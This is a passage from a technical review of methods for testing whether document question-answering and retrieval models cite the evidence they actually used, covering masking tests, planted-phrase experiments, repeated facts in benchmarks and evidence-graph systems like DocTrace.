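If a model gives the same answer after the cited region is masked, that is also weaker evidence of an unfaithful citation than it seems. According to Wallat and colleagues, if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from a different document or from memory. A model that used the table on page 3 at first, and the summary line once the table was masked, meets this condition. The masking test correctly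 shows that the table was unnecessary, but the original citation was still faithful.

### Planting words in another document

The experiment by Wallat and colleagues is probably the best-known evidence on unfaithful citations. They added words to another document instead of hiding the cited one. The idea is that irrelevant additions should not affect a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same.

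Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. For each question from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, they gave the model five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had written and cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage and had the model answer again.

When Wallat and colleagues appended the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage for it in 12 percent of cases. The rate was 57 percent for passages the model had classified as relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else. They conclude that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful.

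The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. The 57 percent measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how many of the original citations were unfaithful. The model may have taken its answer from the right passage both times and cited the other one the second time because it contained matching words. The result does show that matching words are often enough to attract a citation.

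*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

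They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often, in percent, each model cited a retrieved passage that it had ignored before the planting. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
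| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan report that the planted words moved about one in seven of the original Qwen model's citations on the Wikipedia datasets. That fits the results for Natural Questions and HAGRID, but across all three Wikipedia datasets the words moved 145 of 1,123 citations, which is closer to one in eight.

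The new control does not explain the drop from 57 to 14 percent. The control repeats the run without the planted words, which restores the original input exactly for a passage that the model had ignored. Because the model always picks the most probable next token, it produces the original answer and ignores the passage again. The control rate is therefore zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

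The control, which omits the planted words, matters for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When any citation of such a passage counts, the rate is 100 percent without the planted words, because the testers chose passages that the model was already citing, and 79 to 90 percent with them. The high rate after planting therefore does not show that the planted words attract citations. Counting only citations attached to the matching sentence gives 11 to 20 percent.

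Several other differences could explain the gap between 57 and 14 percent. One is that Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63 to 70 percent of cases in which the old phrase reappeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If the planted passage was never cited in the excluded cases, including them would lower the 57 percent to between 36 and 40 percent, still well above 14.

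The number of citations allowed per statement may matter more. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so the doctored passage can be cited alongside the correct one. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage had to replace the correct one. The models, the search systems and the rules for choosing the planted words also differed. Neither experiment isolates any of these factors, so no single rate of unfaithful citation can be applied to other systems.

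Agents trained with rewards for correct answers did not cite significantly more faithfully than the original Qwen model on any dataset, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The agents were also trained to search, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them fixed passages instead.

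A more charitable reading of all these results is that a model told to answer from the passages and cite them can reasonably cite the cartoon summary once the words are in it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies.

### Video models whose boxes pass a location check

The closest published counterpart to the worked example is a study of video question answering. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (November 2026) trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to answer questions about videos through evidence chains, in which each step gives a time span and a box. They then blacked out the boxes a model had cited and asked the same questions again. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same sizes at random positions on the same frames.

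The tests used CLEVRER, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with colliding objects, and NExT-QA, a dataset of real videos, such as one of a baby crawling towards a dog. The first two rows of the table pool results from five models, one row per dataset. The last two rows cover two models. All figures are the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| What the mask covers | CLEVRER | NExT-QA |
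|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| Boxes of the same size elsewhere | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Named people and objects on every frame | – | 10.2 |
| Control for that mask | – | 5.5 |

On CLEVRER, covering the cited boxes made more than twice as many answers wrong as the control did, while on NExT-QA the two masks had almost the same effect. The usual check of whether a box is in the right place did not reveal this difference. For the models trained on CLEVRER chains, 76 to 78 percent of the boxes matched the named object at an IoU of 0.5. On NExT-QA, 60 to 62 percent matched the output of an object detector, compared with 17 to 19 percent for random boxes.

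The NExT-QA boxes pass that check only in relative terms. A person who reviewed 301 steps found that the box was on the named person or object in only 52 percent of them. But misplaced boxes don't explain the small gap, because the gap stayed near zero when every box in the chain matched the detector's output.

Prior knowledge partly explains why hiding the cited boxes changed so few answers. When every frame was black, only 29 percent of the correct NExT-QA answers became wrong, compared with 48 percent on CLEVRER. The models answered "yes" or "no" to each of five answer options separately, so always answering "no" would be right 80 percent of the time. But even among the answers that needed the video, hiding the cited boxes changed 4.5 percent, and the control changed 3.9 percent.

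The placement of the random control boxes also matters, because overlap with the cited boxes makes the two masks more alike. NExT-QA boxes are large, so the random boxes covered 38 to 40 percent of the cited area on average. The gap between the two masks' effects was just as small when the boxes didn't overlap. Covering the cited boxes changed 2.3 percent of answers, so those boxes can't account for more than that share.

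The most convincing explanation is that the models often relied on the cited person or object, but it was also visible on frames they hadn't cited. A chain typically cites a person or object on two of the 16 frames, while the detector finds it on 14. Covering it on all 14 changed 10.2 percent of the answers, almost twice as many as the control.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy had in effect trained their models to cite this way, and nothing in the training made the answer depend on the box. A larger model that was given the correct answers wrote the NExT-QA training chains. In a manual check of 100 chains, 92 only located and described things and contained no reasoning about causes.

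The main lesson for documents is that a box can be in the right place without the answer depending on it. The choice of control also matters, because CLEVRER scenes are mostly empty and a random box usually covers background. For one model whose boxes were mostly misplaced, the gap disappeared when the control happened to cover another object. Most pages have white margins, so a fair control on a document should cover about as much text as the cited box, preferably in a similar element such as another table.

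A positive gap shows that a chain points to pixels that matter for the answer, but not that the model used the chain to reach that answer. Models trained without chains also depended on the annotated evidence in CLEVRER. The same caution applies to Xiang and colleagues' masking of the chains in DocTrace.

The percentages don't apply directly to documents. A figure in a contract is much harder to guess than a "yes" or "no", and most facts don't appear on nearly every page the way a baby appears in nearly every frame. Yuan and colleagues measured an 84 percent loss for facts stated in only one place, which suggests that well-placed citations on documents could produce far larger gaps. Larger models may also behave differently from these small ones.

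### Withholding answers that survive the mask

Varun Kotte's EVICT method (CVF's *GRAIL-V* workshop proceedings, 2026) applies the masking test to individual answers. It covers the region the model cites, asks the question again and withholds the answer if it hasn't changed. This tests whether the cited evidence is necessary, although the paper's title describes the method as verifying that evidence is sufficient.

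The rule improves accuracy only if wrong answers stay the same under the mask more often than correct ones do. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 70 of them correct. If 14 correct and 18 wrong answers stay the same, EVICT withholds those 32 and keeps 68. Of these, 56 are correct, so accuracy rises from 70 to 82 percent. If instead 30 correct and 6 wrong answers stay the same, EVICT keeps 64 answers, 40 of them correct, and accuracy falls to 62.5 percent.

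Kotte found something like the second case on questions about charts. According to Yuan and colleagues, the chart answers that survived masking were mostly correct, and Kotte advises against using the test on such questions. One possible reason is that a chart often contains the same information in another form. If the mask hides the number above a bar, the model can still estimate it from the bar's height and the axis. Many chart questions, such as which of two lines is higher, also have few plausible answers.

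Yuan and colleagues estimated how many correct answers the rule would withhold if a model always cited the gold region. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it would withhold 15.7 percent of correct answers when the fact appeared in only one place and 86.2 percent when the input also contained a copy. Kotte also lists such copies as a weakness. Yuan and colleagues don't estimate how many wrong answers the rule would catch.

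EVICT would probably withhold more correct answers if it used a model's own boxes. A box in an empty part of the page hides nothing, so the answer stays the same and EVICT withholds it. That protects a reader from a useless citation, but the answer may well be correct. Before using the rule on a type of document, it would be sensible to measure how often it keeps correct and wrong answers.

### Other reasons an answer changes or survives

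An answer can survive masking because the model learned the hidden fact in training. Testers can exclude questions that a model answers correctly without the document, as CiteVQA did, but this made little difference in the experiment on facts stated in only one place. The share of correct answers that survived fell from 15.7 to 14.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 33.3 to 28.4 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Incomplete masking was a bigger problem for GPT-6.1 Sol. In 14 of its 19 answers that still survived, the input still contained the fact in a place missed by the text search used to select the facts.

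A visible mask can change an answer by itself. A model may treat a black rectangle as a redaction and decline to answer, even if the information is available elsewhere. A control mask corrects for this only if the model reacts to both masks in the same way, and it may be more likely to treat a mask as a redaction in the middle of a table than in a margin. *DeFacto* (2025) addresses a related problem in training by including images with random masks alongside images whose evidence is hidden. This should discourage a model from treating every mask as a sign that evidence is missing.

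Tests can also replace the evidence instead of covering it. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding (2025) used image-editing software to alter the things a model mentioned when explaining its answers to questions about photographs. Across 120 questions, Ding found substantial mismatches between what the explanations mentioned and what affected the answers.

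On the invoice, a tester could change the total in the table on page 3 to €4,310.00, in the same typeface, and leave the summary line alone. If the model then answers €4,310.00, it has read the table. Masking the table can't show this, because the model can still answer from the summary line. The drawback of the edit is that the two totals now conflict, and the model may choose between them in a way it wouldn't on a normal page.

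Larger masks change more answers regardless of what they cover. On NExT-QA, control masks covering about 4 percent of the video changed 2.1 percent of correct answers, and those covering 8.7 percent changed 5.5 percent. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) warns that very destructive edits can make an image uninformative and cause failures unrelated to the evidence, and therefore masks only small patches.

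Matching the control's size to the cited region helps until the cited region becomes very large. If a model cites 60 percent of a page, any control of the same size must cover at least a third of the cited region. A box around the whole page leaves no room for a separate control. As the overlap grows, the measured gap between hiding the cited region and hiding the control shrinks towards zero, even if the answer depends entirely on something inside the cited region.

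Finally, masking a region can also remove context needed to interpret other parts of the page, such as a table's column headings and units. If a model reads an amount from a paragraph but takes "in thousands" from a table's heading, covering the table changes the answer even though the amount came from the paragraph. Covering single rows or cells would help show whether the answer depends on the table's values or only on its heading, but CiteVQA requires citations of whole elements.

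Sufficiency tests have the reverse problem, because they can cut away context just outside the region. When Hormazábal and colleagues left a 15 percent margin around the visible cells, exact matches rose from 66.7 to 74.5 percent with the finer grid and from 64.2 to 72.7 percent with the coarser one. They suggest that relevant areas sometimes fell on the border between cells. A model may therefore fail to answer from a well-chosen region because the region's edge cuts through a number.

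## Facts that appear in several places in a document

Many documents state the same fact more than once, which causes problems for any test that recognizes only one gold region. Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens in two existing benchmarks and how it affects citation scores and masking tests.

The main example of a repeated fact comes from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of 1,082 questions about 135 long PDFs. One question asks for the highest percentage of voters who noticed more mudslinging than in earlier elections. The answer is 92 percent, and the gold evidence is a chart on page 7. The same figure also appears in the text on page 7, and in another chart and a sentence on page 34. A reader could check the answer using page 34 alone, but single-gold scoring counts a citation to that page as wrong.

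### When two regions state the same fact

Yuan and colleagues divide each question into fact units, the separate facts needed to answer it. A question about an invoice total has one fact unit, while a question about a ratio has two, the numerator and the denominator. They exclude questions whose evidence has no particular location, such as how many line plots a report contains.

A region is an instance of a fact if a reader could establish the fact from that region alone. Any instance outside the gold regions is a copy. A strict copy gives the same value for the same entity, such as "fully 92%" in a sentence when the gold chart shows 92%. A loose copy supports the same conclusion less exactly, such as "about a third" when the gold region has 33 percent. Regions that establish a fact only when combined are not copies, and neither are pointers such as "see page 16". On the three-page invoice,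 the summary line is a strict copy of the total in the table, but the note on page 2 is not a copy.

The equivalent evidence set of a fact contains its gold instances and all its strict copies. A citation of any of these should count as evidence for the fact. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) uses a similar idea to test text search, splitting documents into small facts to track which passages repeat each other. In visual documents, the copy often has a different form from the gold region. For example, a sentence may repeat a value from a chart.

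### How common copies are

The second benchmark, MMDocRAG, gives a model 15 candidate quotes per question, a mix of text passages and images, and asks it to cite the relevant ones. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one required fact that also appears outside the gold quotes.

| Sample | Questions | Strict copies | Strict or loose copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc, test sample | 154 | 19.5 | 22.7 |
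| MMLongBench-Doc, development sample | 54 | 42.6 | – |
| MMDocRAG | 196 | 28.1 | 41.8 |

Yuan and colleagues treat the test sample as the main estimate because they used the development sample to work out their annotation rules. The difference between the two samples is too large to plausibly be sampling noise, and they could not fully explain it. MMDocRAG's higher rate is less surprising, because a search system chose the candidate quotes for relevance and would tend to choose passages that repeat each other.

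Copies are most common in financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements and again in a summary. In the two MMLongBench-Doc samples combined, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports (54 percent) had a strict copy, compared with 1 of 24 about tutorials and workshops. In the test sample alone, the rate for financial reports was nearly the same (9 of 17).

The language model Claude did all the annotation. It searched each document's text for the relevant figures and phrases, so it could miss values that appear only inside a picture. Two people then checked 60 questions without seeing Claude's labels. They confirmed strict copies in 28 of the 30 questions where Claude had found them, but both also found copies in 4 of the 30 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free, 2 from each benchmark.

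Yuan and colleagues use these results to correct the rates. If *r* is the original rate, *c* the share of positive labels that the reviewers confirmed and *m* the share of supposedly copy-free questions in which they found a copy, the corrected rate is

$$r'=rc+(1-r)m$$

The corrected rate for the MMLongBench-Doc test sample is 0.195 × 1 + 0.805 × 0.133, or about 30 percent. For MMDocRAG, it is about 34 percent. Copies are therefore probably more common than the original labels indicate, but *m* was estimated from only 15 questions per benchmark. Its 95 percent interval is 4 to 38 percent, so the corrected MMLongBench-Doc rate could be from about 22 to 50 percent.

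The gold pages were also wrong for 12 of the 220 MMLongBench-Doc questions, in some cases because the annotators had entered the printed page number instead of the page's position in the PDF.

### The effect on citation scores

MMDocRAG models choose quotes from a list, so inaccurate coordinates can't affect their scores. Yuan and colleagues rescored the published outputs of 91 systems on their 200 questions. Of the citations that the original metric counted as wrong, 11.4 percent were strict copies of a gold fact. Including loose copies raises the share to 19.1 percent, so most of these citations were still wrong.

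A larger problem is that gold quotes repeated each other in 45.9 percent of the questions. The original metric is an F1 score that lowers a model's recall for each gold quote it doesn't cite, even a repeated one. Suppose the invoice's table and summary line are both gold. A model that cites only the table has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, although the summary line would add no information. The corrected metric counts the summary line as covered and gives the model an F1 of 1. A model that cites both places scores 1 under either metric.

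The correction therefore favours systems that cite sparingly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini cited about five quotes per question and fell from 9th to 19th place and from 10th to 21st. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that MMDocRAG's makers had fine-tuned rose from 20th to 4th, and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models cited only 1.5 to 2 quotes on average. GPT-4.1 stayed first. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, the correction reversed the order of 11.4 percent of all pairs. (It is a coincidence that this matches the share of strict copies among the wrong citations.)

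Counting citations of copies outside the gold annotations as correct, without changing recall, raised the average F1 only from 0.533 to 0.552 and hardly affected the ranking of systems. On this benchmark, requiring systems to cite redundant copies of a fact distorted the comparison between them more than rejecting valid citations did.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to identify supporting quotes without using their annotations. Matching key figures and phrases had a precision of 0.21 against the human review, because the same number can appear with unrelated meanings. Two small VLMs did better as judges, but of the 49 annotated copies that differed in form from the gold evidence, Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 24 and InternVL3-8B missed 13. CiteVQA's relevance judge is a much larger model and may miss fewer, but these copies would be a good test of it.

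### The effect on masking tests

For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 56 facts that had a copy on another page. Each model received six pages, including the gold page and the page with the copy. Three models read page images, and Qwen3-4B read the extracted text. The table shows how many answers were correct without a mask and how many of those stayed correct with one.

| Model | Correct without a mask | Correct with gold masked | Correct with all instances masked | Share missed by the gold-only test |
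|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 25 | 9 | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 20 | 8 | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 30 | 17 | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 19 | 5 | 56% |

The last column gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct under the gold mask but became wrong when the mask covered every annotated instance. For these answers, staying correct under the gold mask doesn't mean that the model answered without using the document.

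The samples are small, and the 95 percent interval for Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs from 37 to 75 percent. Every input also contained a copy by design, but this is fairly realistic. For half of the MMLongBench-Doc questions with a copy on another page, a keyword search returned both the gold page and a copy in its top five pages.

Yuan and colleagues set a limit in advance: at most 20 percent of answers about unrepeated facts that needed the document should survive the gold mask. InternVL3-8B, at 20.4 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol both exceeded it, mostly because some facts were still visible elsewhere in the input. Answers based on those facts survive both masks, so they would lower the percentages in the last column.

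ContextCite, a more elaborate removal test, has the same difficulty. It removes many random combinations of text blocks and estimates how much each block contributes to the answer. With Qwen3-4B, the gold block had an average rank of 2.7 when the fact appeared once and 13.0 when it had a copy. The method had divided the credit among the instances of the fact, which together received about as much as a single gold block did for an unrepeated fact.

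### Masking every copy automatically

Masking all instances requires a list of them, which most benchmarks don't have. Yuan and colleagues built a system that makes one:

1. A VLM reads a crop of the gold or cited region and writes down the fact it provides, along with the key figures and phrases.
2. Software collects text blocks from pages that contain those strings or rank highly in a keyword search.
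3. The VLM checks whether each block establishes the same fact on its own.
4. The software masks the original region and every block that the VLM accepted.

With these masks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still correctly answered 38 percent of the questions it had answered correctly before masking, compared with 86 percent when the masks covered only the gold region and 24 percent when they covered every block with an annotated instance. The automatic method therefore closed 78 percent of the gap between the latter two figures, and the results for InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-4B were almost the same. It worked less well on GPT-6.1 Sol, which still correctly answered 69 percent of such questions.

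Masking every block that contained a key string, without the VLM's check, lowered survival further, to 21 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But this masked three times the area, and only 27 percent of the additional blocks overlapped a known copy, compared with 61 percent with the check. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5 percent of the unrepeated facts, compared with 3.3 percent with the check. Because this mask removes so much else, a changed answer is harder to interpret.

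The automatic method's main weakness is that it misses copies. Across whole documents, it found only 55 percent of the pages with copies, even after a reviewer had added copies that the original annotation lacked. The masking results look better partly because each input had only six pages. In a long document, a single missed copy can preserve the answer. If a fact has three copies and the method finds each one independently 55 percent of the time, it finds all three in only 17 percent of cases. It also searches only for text, so it can't find a copy that appears only as a bar in a chart.

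### Which copy the model read

Even a complete list of a fact's copies would not show where a model found its answer. Whether the model takes an invoice total from the table or from the summary line, it can still answer correctly when only one of them is masked, and it fails only when both are. For example, Qwen3-4B kept 76 percent of its correct answers when the gold region was masked and the same share when only the copies were masked.

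Adding copies of a piece of evidence doesn't show whether a model's answer depends on it. In *CUE-R* (2026), an experiment on text retrieval, duplicating evidence left average correctness at 0.585, while removing or replacing it lowered correctness substantially.

Giving the copies different values, as in the edited invoice described earlier, is more promising, but one edited version isn't enough. If the table shows €4,310.00 and the summary line shows €4,180.00, a model might choose €4,180.00 because it agrees with the prices listed elsewhere. The tester therefore needs a second version with the two totals swapped. A model that takes the total from the table will change its answer, while a model that selects a particular amount wherever it appears will give the same answer both times. Faithful citations should point to the place that shows the value the model gave.

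The closest experiments use two separate sources rather than two places in one document. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) paired 229 charts with written reports that supported different answers, then made either the chart or the report harder to read. All six open models they scored shifted away from a degraded chart more strongly than from a degraded report, and the pattern remained when a picture of a table replaced the chart. On arithmetic problems, five of the six models did the opposite, so a preference found on one type of document may not apply to another. The prompt also stated that the sources conflicted, which an ordinary user's question would not.

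In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) included page images from DocVQA, each paired with a text passage that supported a different answer. Qwen3.5-4B tended to prefer the page's answer when the image was sharp and the passage's answer when it was even slightly blurred.

They also tested whether models follow a single source or combine the two. Their formula predicts a model's preference between the two answers when it sees both sources:

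$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

Here *s* is the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the passage and the image each shift those odds on their own, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it sees only the question. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ account for how much a model relies on text and on images. Across three datasets, the formula explained between 69 and 86 percent of the variation in preferences, depending on the model. A rule that follows whichever source produces the more confident answer explained only 45 to 61 percent.

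If models combine copies in the same way, an answer may not come from any single place. The summary line and the table could both make the correct total more probable. But the comparison between Barua and colleagues' formula and the single-source rule is uneven, because they fitted the formula's weights to the data, while the rule had nothing to fit. With both weights fixed at 1, the formula explained only 2.5 to 10.8 percentage points more than the rule.

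A model might also notice that the copies conflict and report both values. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, planted errors in 534 webpages, slides and posters to test whether models could detect them. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did much better than the others, so stronger models may be harder to test with conflicting copies. None of these experiments changed one copy of a fact within a document and checked whether the model cited the copy that matched its answer. The annotations that Yuan and colleagues released would be a good starting point for such an experiment, since they record where many of the copies are.

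### Gold regions chosen by masking

Benchmarks that choose gold regions by masking one element at a time tend to lose questions about facts that appear more than once. Yuan and colleagues compared their annotations with DocAttriBench, whose filter is meant to remove ambiguous cases. The filter kept 78 of 115 questions about facts that appear once (68 percent), but only 11 of 30 about repeated facts (37 percent). Without the filter's records, they could not show that repetition caused the removals, though one would expect such a filter to have this effect. The remaining gold regions were mostly accurate, but the benchmark contains fewer of the questions for which a single gold region is least appropriate.

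CiteVQA's masking procedure avoids one of MMDocRAG's problems, because it doesn't require a model to cite two elements that merely repeat each other. But it doesn't record copies outside the evidence package, although the relevance judge can accept a citation of one, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They did not audit CiteVQA, so it is unknown how many of its questions have copies.

Copies are unlikely to explain the very poor results of open models on CiteVQA. With boxes, at least 82 percent of the correct answers from each model that Liu and colleagues tested had failing evidence. Even if a third of those answers concerned facts with copies, and every failing citation among them was actually valid, about half of the correct answers would still have bad evidence. Copies could matter more for GPT-5.4, which had failing evidence for between 13 and 41 percent of its correct answers, although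 the relevance judge should already accept many of them.

### Disagreement over the box

People may draw different boxes around a fact even when it appears only once. For ViDoRe V3, Loison and colleagues merged each annotator's boxes on a page into one area, then compared these areas between annotators. The mean IoU was only 0.50.

The averages suggest that agreement varied widely. For any one pair of areas, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so if every pair had the mean IoU of 0.50, the mean F1 would be 0.67 rather than the reported 0.60. Both averages would result if a quarter of pairs had no overlap and the rest had an IoU of 0.67. Large differences in box size could have a similar effect, so the averages don't show how often annotators chose entirely different places. Some annotators may have marked different copies of a fact on the same page.

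When a fact appears in several places, scoring each model against the annotator it matches best helps only if at least one annotator marked the place that the model cites.

Ma and colleagues and De Grandis and colleagues require whole elements, which makes boundaries more consistent within a benchmark, but rules can still differ between benchmarks. In *SciEGQA*, annotators mark regions before anyone writes the questions, which prevents them from fitting a box to a particular answer. Its regions include any caption or note needed to understand a figure or table, while CiteVQA requires separate boxes for these. If a table's note takes up more space than the table, a box around both would be correct under *SciEGQA*'s rules but would have an IoU below 0.5 with CiteVQA's gold table.

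## Evidence chains as a record of the model's reasoning

When a model cites only one box and that box is wrong, a reader can't tell why. The model may have opened the wrong page, picked the wrong table on the right page, or read the right table and drawn the wrong conclusion. An evidence chain splits the answer into steps that a reader can check one at a time.

*VisProve* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers and cites its evidence, and gives examples of errors that these citations expose. The system answered a ranking question about CMOS technology correctly, but drew its box around the text next to the relevant chart. Another question required both an introductory passage and a later figure. The system cited only the passage and misidentified two ion species, so the page it didn't cite is the obvious place to look for the source of the mistake. In a third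 case, it cited a plot but not the separate legend, and gave a vague description based on colour.

A chain is useful in this way only if it records how the model reached its answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a model can reach a correct answer through steps that don't match the image, or follow accurate steps to a wrong conclusion. Evaluations therefore have to measure the quality of a chain separately from the correctness of the answer.

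### One question in DocTrace

DocTrace, which Xiang and colleagues released in August 2026, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes its chain as a graph. One of its training examples is a letter with the question "Who is the sender?" The system handles it as follows:

1. The model looks at every page at a resolution of 512 pixels and lists the pages that probably contain evidence. Here that is page 0, the first page. The low resolution is necessary because at 1,568 pixels, any document of more than 80 pages would overflow a context window of 128,000 tokens.
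2. A parser, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, divides the chosen page into blocks. Block 13 contains the word "Sincerely," and block 15 contains "Mrs. Daniel L. Schlafly".
3. Software draws an outline and a label around each block. The model receives this marked page, now at 1,568 pixels, and writes the graph. One node cites block 13 as the closing of the letter, another cites block 15 as the name typed below it, and a third combines them into the inference that Mrs. Schlafly is the sender.
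4. The model writes out the reasoning in words and gives the answer. If the pages don't contain one, it should write "Not answerable".

If the model had named the recipient instead, the graph would show whether it had cited the wrong block or misinterpreted the right one.

Xiang and colleagues describe the last two steps as a product of two probabilities: that of the graph *G* given the parsed blocks *B* and the question *Q*, and that of the answer *A* given only the graph and the question, $P(A\mid G,Q)$. But the model still has the blocks and the page images in its input when it writes the answer, so the second probability should be $P(A\mid G,B,Q)$. The model could read the name directly from the page without using its graph.

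The training doesn't rule this out either. The model first trained on example graphs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and GPT-5.5 checked. It then went through reinforcement learning, where the answer had 70 percent of the reward weight and the graph had 30 percent. Xiang and colleagues call the graph portion a "graph faithfulness" reward, but it mainly measures how closely the graph resembles the reference graph. A model can earn it by imitating Gemini's explanation, even if it based its own answer on something else.

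### Finding the stage that failed

Xiang and colleagues tested DocTrace on MMLongBench-Doc. They first checked the form of 1,049 graphs, which together cited 3,122 pieces of evidence. The cited block existed for 99.5 percent of these pieces, 99.6 percent of the graphs were well formed, and every final answer was connected to at least one cited block. DocTrace's accuracy on the benchmark was 52.9 percent, so a well-formed graph does not mean that the answer is correct.

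Measured against the benchmark's annotations for 813 answerable questions, DocTrace's cited pages had an F1 of 72.5 percent, with a precision of 75.9 percent and a recall of 71.7 percent. Because this comparison covers only pages, a graph that cites the wrong table on the right page gets full credit, and it is unknown how often DocTrace cites the right region.

Separating the stages did help explain the errors, because it provided information that an answer with a single box wouldn't have. When the first stage had found all the gold pages, DocTrace answered 61.7 percent of single-page questions and 60.2 percent of multi-page questions correctly. However, the first stage found all the gold pages for 78.3 percent of single-page questions and only 46.5 percent of multi-page ones. Multi-page questions were therefore harder mainly because the first stage missed pages, and the obvious remedy is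 better page selection.

The same figures show that many correct answers didn't need the gold evidence. When the gold page was missing, DocTrace still answered 20 percent of single-page questions correctly, and these made up about 8 percent of its correct answers to single-page questions. About 30 percent of the correct answers to multi-page questions were given when at least one gold page was missing. The model that wrote these answers never received the missing page, so it must have used a copy, another clue, or something it had learned in training, or else guessed. Some of the page annotations may also be wrong.

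Unanswerable questions are a more serious problem for readers. DocTrace invented an answer to 73 of 244 such questions. It did so more often when its first stage had selected more pages as input, at a rate of 28.8 percent with one page and 44.4 percent with three or more.

### Hiding the cited blocks

Xiang and colleagues masked blocks to test whether correct answers to answerable questions depended on the cited evidence. Masking all the blocks cited in a graph changed 264 of 319 answers (82.8 percent). Masking the same number of uncited blocks changed 30 of 313 (9.6 percent).

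The test began with 363 correct answers, so 44 are missing from the first result and 50 from the second. The paper mentions a "control condition" that cases had to meet but doesn't define it. The exclusions can't explain the gap. Even if none of the 44 had changed under the first mask and all 50 had changed under the second, the rates would be 72.7 and 22.0 percent.

The control is a bigger concern, because it matched the number of blocks but not their size. If the cited block is a large table and the uncited one is a page number, the two masks hide very different amounts of content. DocTrace had also trained on 2,718 examples in which the necessary detail was missing and the right response was to refuse. It may therefore be especially likely to refuse when a relevant table has a gap, even if it could have found the answer elsewhere.

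Page selection probably raised the 82.8 percent too. Once the cited block is hidden, the model can't use a copy on a page that the first stage didn't select. Yuan and colleagues found that most correct answers stay correct with the cited block hidden when the input includes a copy. DocTrace's answers did depend on the cited blocks, given the few pages it had, but the rate would probably be lower for a model that reads the whole document.

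The other 17.2 percent, or 55 answers, stayed the same without any of their cited evidence. Some may have come from a copy of that evidence on the same page, and others may have been easy to guess. The graph may also have left out the block that the model used. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last would clearly make the graph a false record.

A changed answer also does not confirm every part of a graph. The graphs cite about three blocks on average, and the test hides them all at once. In the letter, covering both blocks removes the sender's name, so the answer should change even if the model did not use "Sincerely". Hiding one block at a time would show which blocks affected the answer.

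Inferences aren't on the page, so they need a different test. Suppose an invoice lists a subtotal of €3,800.00 and tax of €380.00, and a third node in the graph gives their sum, €4,180.00. A tester could change that node to €4,310.00 and let the model continue. An answer of €4,310.00 would show that the model relied on the written sum, while €4,180.00 would suggest that it had recalculated the total or had already determined it before the change. Xiang and colleagues didn't run this kind of test, and they acknowledge that masking doesn't establish that the model internally follows the graph.

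### Marks, coordinates and plain text

Because DocTrace cites labelled blocks, it never has to write coordinates, which removes one common source of wrong boxes. Xiang and colleagues compared the marked pages with a version that had clean page images and a text list of each block's label, type and coordinates. Accuracy fell from 50.3 to 48.1 percent overall and from 37.7 to 32.5 percent on multi-page questions. (These figures are from before reinforcement learning.)

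In this comparison, the coordinates were part of the model's input, and the model didn't have to produce them in either version. The version without marks also lacked the enlarged crops of charts and figures, which could explain some of the difference. The outcome measured was answer accuracy, so the result doesn't show that marks lead to better citations.

In another comparison, replacing the graph with ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy from 50.3 to 47.8 percent, mostly because the model answered more of the unanswerable questions. On single-page questions, step-by-step reasoning did slightly better than the graph, with 53.2 percent against 51.7. The graph therefore seems to help mainly with combining information from several pages and recognizing when evidence is missing.

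### Chains made of boxes

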